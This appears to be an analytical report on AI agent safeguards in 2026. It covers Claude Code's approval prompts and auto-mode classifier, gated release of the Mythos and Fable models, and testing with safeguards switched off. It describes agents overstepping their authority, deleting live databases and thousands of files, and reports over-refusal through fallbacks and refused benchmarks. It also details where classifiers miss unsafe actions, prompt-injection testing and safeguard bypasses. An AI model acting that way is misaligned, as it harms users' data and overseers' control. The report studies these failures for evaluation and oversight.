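A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 1 in 100 requested commands were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. Approval rates for plans are also a poor comparison, because a plan contains more to disagree with and the option for rejecting one, "No, keep planning", lets the user ask for changes. The rise from 93% to 97% may reflect a different mix of users or commands.

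Users' settings are better evidence that people had stopped checking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The rule covered every shell command for 5% of users, and for another 43% it covered a programming language such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed altogether. Many users had removed the safeguard themselves before Anthropic changed the default.

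*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey, found similar habits among 203 developers who used coding agents, mostly Claude Code. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of this group, 61% said they often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because they were completed suspiciously fast.

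The prompts also gave people little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these cases and uninformative prompts to 31, with some overlap. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the script contains, so even an attentive user can't judge it without opening the file.

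### Experienced users approved less and interrupted more

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published a month before auto mode, Anthropic compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

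Anthropic suggests that experienced users had changed how they supervised the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something went wrong instead of approving each step. If so, they had not simply stopped paying attention.

The company acknowledges other explanations. The default settings pushed beginners towards manual approval, so some users may only have been adjusting the product to suit themselves. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks, which needed more correction. The comparison covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been willing to use automatic approval from the start.

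The interruptions are also weak evidence about safety, because a person who notices that the agent has misunderstood the task may still miss a command that deletes the wrong folder. Users most often stepped in to provide missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five common reasons that Anthropic lists was a dangerous command. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 34% of developers said they intervened over risky or destructive commands, while 65% did so when the agent misunderstood the task.

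### A planted command in a test project

Anthropic tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

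They rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Combining the two checks would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. They were a poor backup because they were least likely to notice the commands that the classifier missed.

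Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the laboratory research on complacency, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can explain only part of the problem, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

Anthropic designed the study and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing to lose, and they could reasonably assume that a command in a test environment would do no harm. People may be more careful with their own files. But knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made the testers more careful, so the figure for ordinary users could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

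Other research supports the general finding that people approve actions they should reject. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Yan compared approval of each action, review by a model, and rules that participants wrote. The participants' rules blocked the least overreach, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

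### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

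These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic has not published how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

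The users also differed, because auto mode was still optional in May and June, and people who chose it may have had safer tasks or better backups. Anthropic also used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode did not make things worse, but it can't show that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half.

### How much the classifier misses

The classifier's catch rate depends heavily on the kind of danger. In Anthropic's first test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, such as deleting something that seemed to be in the way. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

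Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, deliberately tested unclear requests. They gave the agent 128 tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs, where it could easily affect someone else's jobs. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of the unsafe actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. The classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check.

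In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks in the autumn with a newer version of Claude Code. Its classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the user's authority and blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions. The equivalent checkers missed 93% of unauthorized actions in OpenAI's Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code.

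| Test | Harmful or unauthorized actions | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted commands (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of overreach (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Unclear requests (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 54% |
| Unclear requests (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

The last two tests were meant to be hard, and their results don't contradict Anthropic's. In most of the cases across the three products, the agent broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read, so no classifier could have had access to it. The user might have known the rule, because people usually know which files are theirs. Manual approval may therefore work better on unclear requests than on planted commands, but none of these tests compared people with the classifier on unclear requests.

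Yang and colleagues also found a simple remedy, which was to add a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch. When they resubmitted the recorded actions with this sentence, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its unnecessary blocks from 42% to 2%. (The 67% comes from a repeat of the original test, because the classifier's decisions vary from run to run.) When the agents redid the whole tasks with the added sentence, they no longer proposed any unauthorized actions. Users who know that the classifier relies on the wording of the request can get much better protection from it.

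Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page, is a separate danger. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude models running in auto mode, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode's safeguards. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average. The result is therefore reassuring about the models, but it is almost no evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

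In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's testing instructions tell the agent to install a second, malicious package.

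### Reported accidents

News outlets have reported several serious accidents with Claude Code. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. In September the agent reportedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*), including data that could have helped to reverse the damage (Antipov, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, 2026).

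The July accident happened before auto mode became the default and the September one afterwards, but two cases can't show whether the change mattered. Answering that would require knowing which permission mode was in use in each accident and how many sessions were run in each mode. In *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters* (2026), Kayser-Bril warns that any list of such cases may be cherry-picked, leaving out a much larger number of helpful uses.

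The September accident shows a weakness of supervising by interruption. Someone who checks on the agent every few minutes would probably be too late to stop a deletion that takes 103 seconds.

In another accident, a developer lost a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives an automatic fallback to an older model, Opus 4.8, as a possible contributing cause. If it did contribute, a safeguard meant for a different danger made the deletion more likely.

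### Whether the prompts gave false confidence

If ordinary users catch as few dangerous commands as the testers did, the approval prompts masked very little. The main risk was that users would credit the prompts for a lack of accidents.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 64% said they often approved some type of action without close review, so at least 27% did both. These developers relied on a check they did not always carry out, although some may have skimmed requests for web access but read deletion commands closely.

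Other results suggest that many users understood the risk and accepted it. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though only 46 people knew of no such problem. Most respondents also said they were very concerned about unsafe commands. They may have decided that the benefit was worth the risk. The people who bypassed the prompts had even less reason to think the prompts were protecting them.

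Managers and regulators were probably easier to mislead than users. They could know that a person had approved every command without knowing whether the person had read the commands. Only 20% of the developers in the survey logged or audited the agent's actions, so most teams would have had little evidence to check afterwards. This is an inference, as the survey did not cover what managers believed.

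### What users know about the classifier

Auto mode masks much more harm than the approval prompts did. If its classifier catches 89% of harmful actions, switching it off would increase visible harm about ninefold. Yang and colleagues found that the classifier missed 54% on unclear requests, where switching it off would less than double visible harm. A user can't tell from a clean record which of these situations applies.

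Claude Code shows users a notification for most actions its classifier blocks and lists them under a "Recently blocked" tab. But a harmful action that the classifier misses looks like any other command until someone discovers the damage.

Anthropic has described the remaining risk in different ways. Its documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and the August announcement recommends that a person review important changes to live systems. But Willison quotes Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, telling an audience of engineers that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Someone who remembers only that remark, or the 89% figure, would be too confident about unclear requests and about edits that the classifier never checks.

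Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were less sure about decisions and data use behind the scenes. A classifier that silently approves most actions is one of the things they can't see. In *The Mirage of Safety*, Abouzahra (2026) proposes that people become less vigilant when an AI interprets risks for them, but the planned experiments have not yet tested this.

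The question now also applies to people who don't write code. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Kayser-Bril looked for research on how language models affect non-programmers' security habits and had found none by March.

### When the program asks again

A prompt that appears after repeated blocks may get more attention than the old ones, because it is rare and usually follows signs of trouble. But users may have learned that most blocks are false alarms. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and 83% of dangerous ones. If 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, at those rates it would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones, so only about one block in six would be justified. A user who has seen mostly false alarms has reason to approve the action, especially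 since approval restarts auto mode.

People who began with auto mode have also had little practice at judging commands, like the later generations of plant operators Bainbridge worried about. But they haven't spent months clicking "approve", so they may read approval prompts more attentively. No published test has compared them with users who learned under the old default.

Users who switch to manual approval for sensitive work may also not be asked to approve every command. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad rules that let commands run without a prompt, such as a rule that allows any Python command, and it restores them when the user leaves auto mode. Almost half of active command-line users had such a rule in June. One of them could switch to manual approval before changing a live database, expecting to see every command, and get no prompt for a Python script that deletes the database.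 The classifier would no longer check the script either.

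## Access limits and refusals on Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026

While Anthropic was phasing out approval prompts in Claude Code, it was changing who could use its most capable models and what they could use them for. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public but sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Three days later, a US government order led it to withdraw Fable 5 for almost three weeks. In August it relaxed the biology restriction. These changes are well documented, but hardly anyone recorded what users, outsiders or officials believed about the models at each stage.

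OpenAI had tried a similar form of staged access in 2019 with its language model GPT-2.

### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI built it in four sizes but released only the smallest in February 2019, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts. It also withheld the code and the training data, according to Synced (2019), and AI researchers criticized the decision.

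| Month in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Larger versions might be misused |
| May | 355 million | Online discussion of misuse had declined |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; machine-written text was hard to detect |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements, and by consulting security experts and policymakers. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, and a few explicit plans, but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and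 the researchers thought news coverage had prompted the discussion.

Finding no misuse is informative only if the search would probably have found any that existed. Suppose OpenAI's monitoring would detect 80% of projects by amateurs but 5% of those by governments. If there were three of each, it would have less than a 1% chance of missing all the amateur projects and an 86% chance of missing all the government ones. Solaiman and colleagues drew a similar distinction. They concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than the team had thought, but they could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals.

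The record also came from weaker models than the one OpenAI was about to release. The public had not used the largest version before November, so its clean record was partly a result of the restriction. OpenAI relied on tests to judge that version. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the averages for the three larger versions were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest one. The ratings were reasonable evidence of how convincing the text would be, but not of other dangers. For example, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

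Cornell and Middlebury were two of four research partners with early access to the full model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says that staged release may not reveal every way people will use a model, and that auditors may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. It suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access. OpenAI published Middlebury's unflattering result, so there is no sign of such pressure there.

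We also can't tell whether withholding GPT-2 prevented any harm. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, so a capable attacker may not have needed OpenAI's copy.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic gave different people the same model with different safeguards, whereas OpenAI released progressively larger models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its other announcements and the news summary *Fable's Return and Fallout* describe the main steps.

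| Date in 2026 | What changed | What the public could use |
|---|---|---|
| April | Selected partners get Mythos Preview | No Mythos-class model |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, and Mythos 5 for partners | Fable 5, with a weaker model answering almost all biology questions |
| June 12 | US export controls; Anthropic suspends both models | Neither model |
| June 26 | Government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again | Neither model |
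| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Fable 5, with more fallbacks during coding |
| August 7 | Anthropic announces a retrained biology classifier | Fable 5, with about 85% fewer biology fallbacks |

The April partners in Project Glasswing were cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered Mythos so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, yet it released a public version less than three months later.

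Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's apps passed it to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. They did the same for suspected distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, because the new model could help with real laboratory research and therefore with weapons.

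At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions and wrote that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in the rest. The rate varies widely between users, and a novelist could use Fable all day without a fallback. But Fable refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions that the testing company Vals AI tried, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the newsletter The Batch. A biology student might therefore get a fallback for almost every question.

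### The safety margin

Anthropic classifies requests as clearly harmless, harmful, or "dual-use", meaning they could serve either purpose. Dual-use requests are common in biology. The blood pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

No classifier can separate these groups perfectly. Loukides, who writes about technology for O'Reilly Radar, explains that a classifier is guaranteed to catch every dangerous request only if it rejects everything. Anthropic's compromise is a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. The company made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

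The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model or its classifiers to allow something they should block. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary will usually reach only the requests in the margin.

A company can narrow the margin by moving the boundary, which lets more harmless requests through but weakens protection against harmful ones. It can also train a better classifier, which may let more harmless requests through without missing more harmful ones. Users see fewer fallbacks either way, so they can't tell from the change whether the company has accepted more risk.

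Anthropic describes its August update as an improvement to the classifier. The company rewrote the rules that define allowed and blocked content, asked experts for feedback, and trained the classifier on new examples. Its announcement doesn't give the catch rate before or after the change, so outsiders can't check how much of the 85% drop came from greater accuracy and how much from accepting more risk.

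### The hidden safeguard

For its first few days, Fable also had the hidden safeguard that weakened its answers about building frontier AI, including help with the software that trains large models. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. In the current version, *System Card* (2026), Anthropic explains that it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards.

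Goldman collected objections from AI researchers and policy experts. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. A visible notice would address Lambert's complaint about secrecy, but Howard's objection applies to any version of the restriction.

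*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes in full Anthropic's technical reason for keeping the safeguard hidden. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so it interrupts fewer harmless requests. Part of the hidden safeguard's protection thus came from users' false belief that they were getting Fable's best answer, which left them no reason to rephrase the question.

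When Anthropic replaced the hidden version with a visible fallback, it warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the notice but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction.

Disclosing a hidden safeguard can also create a false belief. Users cannot tell which answers were weakened on purpose, so they may start to suspect sabotage whenever an answer is poor. The company estimates that Fable's hidden safeguard affects 0.03% of traffic. If another 5% of answers are poor for ordinary reasons, the safeguard accounts for only about 1 in 170 poor answers, and an average user who blames it will nearly always be wrong. But if the classifier flags 20% of an AI researcher's requests, the safeguard accounts for about five in six of that person's poor answers.

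### What outside testers measured

Independent testers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Because Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on some requests, testers had to choose between scoring the whole product, including Opus 4.8's answers, and trying to score Fable alone.

Vals AI published both kinds of score for Fable on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 as a fallback for questions Fable refused, the score was 93.18%, which ranked second. When Vals counted each refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions after Fable refused them. Fable therefore answered at most 62% of the questions itself, and got at least 89% of those right. Someone who saw only the lower score would badly underestimate Fable's knowledge of science,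 and someone who saw only the higher score might credit Fable with answers that came from Opus.

The problem was most extreme on a coding test. Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* describes how Fable topped the ranking without accepting any questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* likewise reports a 100% fallback rate on a test called ProgramBench. If another model supplied every answer, the result was not evidence about Fable's own coding.

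Testers could correct for this when the fallback was visible, though not always easily. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. The developer interface refused flagged requests unless the developer had turned on a fallback. Under the original hidden safeguard, by contrast, a tester who asked about AI development would have had no record of the intervention and would have scored the weakened answer as Fable's best.

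Anthropic's own results can mislead in the same way. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model, Fable 5 scored 17.1% on a test of business workflows, while the newer, less restricted Opus 5 scored 26.9%. Fable 5 got a zero on every task where its safeguards intervened, so the scores don't show which underlying model is better at the work. A business that would trigger the same safeguards is still right to prefer Opus 5.

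The company also reported that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a coding test, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Because of its safeguards, Fable's score seems to understate the model's ability by about five points, although some of the difference could be due to chance.

Other access conditions prevented some testing. Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because it didn't want to hand over its private questions.

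### The export controls

On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past part of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

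According to Anthropic, the reported method had exposed only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, an executive at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models.

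A large safety margin makes this kind of disagreement more likely. If nine in ten blocked requests are harmless, a random one that gets past the classifier will probably be harmless. Getting it through still counts as bypassing the safeguards on a model its maker had called dangerous, so an official who hears only that someone got past the safeguards could overestimate the danger.

Officials also had reasons for caution. In a brief initial test before the launch, the British AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The industry had no agreed scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners began drafting one, based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find it.

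On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations, but Fable remained unavailable, probably because the government trusted a small group of approved users more than the general public. Someone who followed only these decisions could have concluded that Fable was the more dangerous model, although it had the same abilities and more safeguards.

### A stricter model in July

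Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases in Anthropic's tests. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Mercor, a company that runs its own AI benchmarks, had tested Fable in June and tested it again after its return. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives these results:

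| Task | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: diagnosing faults from monitoring data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A programmer who found Fable worse at debugging in July was right that the product had become worse, but could easily have thought that Anthropic had damaged the model itself. A consultant would have had no reason to notice any change.

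*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users said Fable had become worse. They complained about restrictions on coding, which fits Mercor's results, and about blocks on basic biology questions. But Anthropic had announced a change only to the cybersecurity classifier, and Fable had sent almost all biology questions elsewhere since its release. Users had been able to try the June version for just three days, so some may have mistaken an old restriction for a new one.

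### The August update

By August, blocked biology questions went to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the update would mostly help with everyday health questions, such as the meaning of a lab result, and with learning biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback.

An overall drop of 85% could therefore mean very different things to different people. Suppose users ask 1,000 biology questions:

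| Type of question | Asked | Fallbacks at launch | Fallbacks after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health and education | 900 | 890 | 48 |
| Dual-use research | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Clearly harmful | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 990 | 148 |

In this example, total fallbacks drop by 85%. A student sees them almost disappear and may think Anthropic has lifted the restriction altogether. A virologist who asks only about research sees no change and may think the announcement was false.

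Anthropic has also described the 85% reduction in two different ways. In August it reported 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. When it launched Fable 5.1, it said the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Biologists can better judge what to expect from the later wording, which makes clear that the figure does not cover research.

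Anthropic also partly withdrew the cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1. It allowed the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop ways of exploiting them, and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Professionals who need more access can apply to separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar arrangement for a later model, which the company provides to vetted organizations.

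### What each group could have learned wrongly

When users asked about biology at launch, a notice in the app identified Opus 4.8 as the model that answered, but it gave them no information about Fable's own knowledge of biology. They could still have mistakenly concluded that Fable was useless for the subject, that their question was dangerous, or that the restriction was permanent.

People can also generalize from one block to models they haven't tried. In August, Claude Sonnet 5 blocked a tool that Loukides had used daily for a couple of months to summarize technology news, apparently because a description of a news site mentioned vulnerabilities and exploits. Loukides was "sure" that Opus and Fable would block it too, and so didn't try them. A smaller Claude model ran the tool, as did Sonnet in a new session after Loukides edited the description. Loukides may have been right about Fable,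 whose cybersecurity classifier was strict, but had no direct evidence.

**People without access to Mythos** had to rely on statements by Anthropic and its partners. O'Brien quotes David Sacks, co-leader of a White House advisory council, as saying that Anthropic's chief executive came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks said this had worried everyone, but accepted that the model had advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic released Fable less than three months after the warning, which outsiders could have taken as proof that the company had exaggerated the danger.

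Fable's public record is poor evidence for that conclusion. In the company's tests where no one deliberately tried to evade the classifiers, they kept Fable from making any progress on cyberattack tasks. If Fable caused no serious attacks, the reason could be the classifiers, the model's limits or attackers' lack of interest.

Outsiders also couldn't test some of the abilities Anthropic advertised. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results from "a combination of our Mythos and Opus models" but noted that the company still blocked such research in its most capable model. A biologist who tried Fable and got a fallback might doubt the results, or might believe them and wrongly assume that the public product offered the same ability.

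Partners with fuller access could judge more of the model's abilities, but their experience is also unrepresentative. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners for defensive work, so they probably made few malicious requests. If they saw little misuse, they might underestimate how much would follow a wider release. They might also overestimate how much help ordinary Fable users get with security work.

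The safeguards removed also differed between partner programmes. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, while Anthropic planned to give biologists a version that kept those safeguards but lacked the biology and chemistry ones. Experts from the two groups could therefore disagree about how capable or restricted the model was, even if each described their own experience accurately.

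Officials could overestimate the danger from a minor bypass, as critics of the export controls believed they had, or rely on a test done before the safeguards changed. Anthropic reported in June that US government researchers agreed its old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". It changed the biology classifier in August and later allowed Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities. These changes may not have weakened the safeguards, but the June assessment was too early to measure their effect.

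### Whether users came back

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people who gave up on Fable for biology returned after August. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, which covered the update, quotes an observer's joke that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". This is the closest thing to evidence of a lasting impression, but the observer may have tried the new version, repeated an old complaint or just wanted to be funny.

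Anthropic could check its usage records to see how many people who got biology fallbacks before the update asked another biology question afterwards. It would need to compare them with similar users who had asked few biology questions before. Even then, other changes would complicate the result. Fable was unavailable for almost three weeks in June, and after July 12 subscribers had to pay extra for full access, so some users may have stayed away because of the price. People could also use Opus 5, another capable model, for biology, and some may have found it good enough.

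Return visits would also be an imperfect measure of belief. Someone might know about the update but have no more biology questions, while someone else might ask one out of habit and discover the change by accident. In the experiment with face-recognition models, people adjusted to a better model without noticing the switch, because they saw its results in every search. People who have stopped asking Fable about biology can't adjust this way, because they don't see its answers.

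## Safety evaluations run with safeguards switched off

A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, as Fable 5's two scores on graduate science questions showed. Companies and government testers therefore switch off some of a model's safeguards before testing what it can do.

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed that models being tested with safeguards switched off had acted against real organizations. Testers used to safeguarded models may have misjudged the same models without safeguards, but there is little evidence for this explanation. A mistaken belief that the test network was sealed explains Anthropic's incidents better, but it doesn't explain UK AISI's.

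### Three versions of the same model

An auditor can test a model in at least three versions. The released product has all its safeguards, including classifiers. A second version runs without the classifiers but still refuses some requests because of its training. A third, often called "helpful-only", has extra training so that it refuses almost nothing.

| Version | What an auditor learns | What remains unknown |
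|---|---|---|
| Released product | What users can get from it today | What would happen if a safeguard failed or the company withdrew it |
| Without classifiers | How the model behaves when only its training restrains it | Its full ability on tasks it refuses |
| Helpful-only | Roughly what the model is able to do | How often the released model would do it |

Suppose a helpful-only version of a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 dangerous questions. If training makes the model refuse 80% of such questions, the version without classifiers gives 12 correct answers. If the classifiers then block 90% of those answers, the product gives about one. All three figures are accurate, but a regulator who sees only the last one can't tell whether the model is unable to answer the questions or safeguards are preventing it from doing so.

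Trained refusals can still lower the score of the version without classifiers, even though people may describe it as having no safeguards. This version is also the one that Mythos 5's invited partners use, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

The helpful-only version matters most when a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that define it. Anyone can then download the model and train it to stop refusing, and the company can't restore the safeguard. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the release model with a version that no longer refused and with versions trained to be as capable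 as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

Removing the refusals barely affected the model's general abilities, but it greatly changed the result on one set of written questions about biological threats. The release model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

Refusals hid much less of the model's ability in OpenAI's other tests. The release model seldom refused questions in the other three biology tests, which mostly asked about harmless laboratory work. It never refused in the cybersecurity tests, and further training made no clear difference there. How much ability a safeguard hides therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

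Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to the existing risk. In OpenAI's biology tests, the strongest version of gpt-oss beat the company's older model o3 on only one test, by a single point. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. In four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and slightly better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1.

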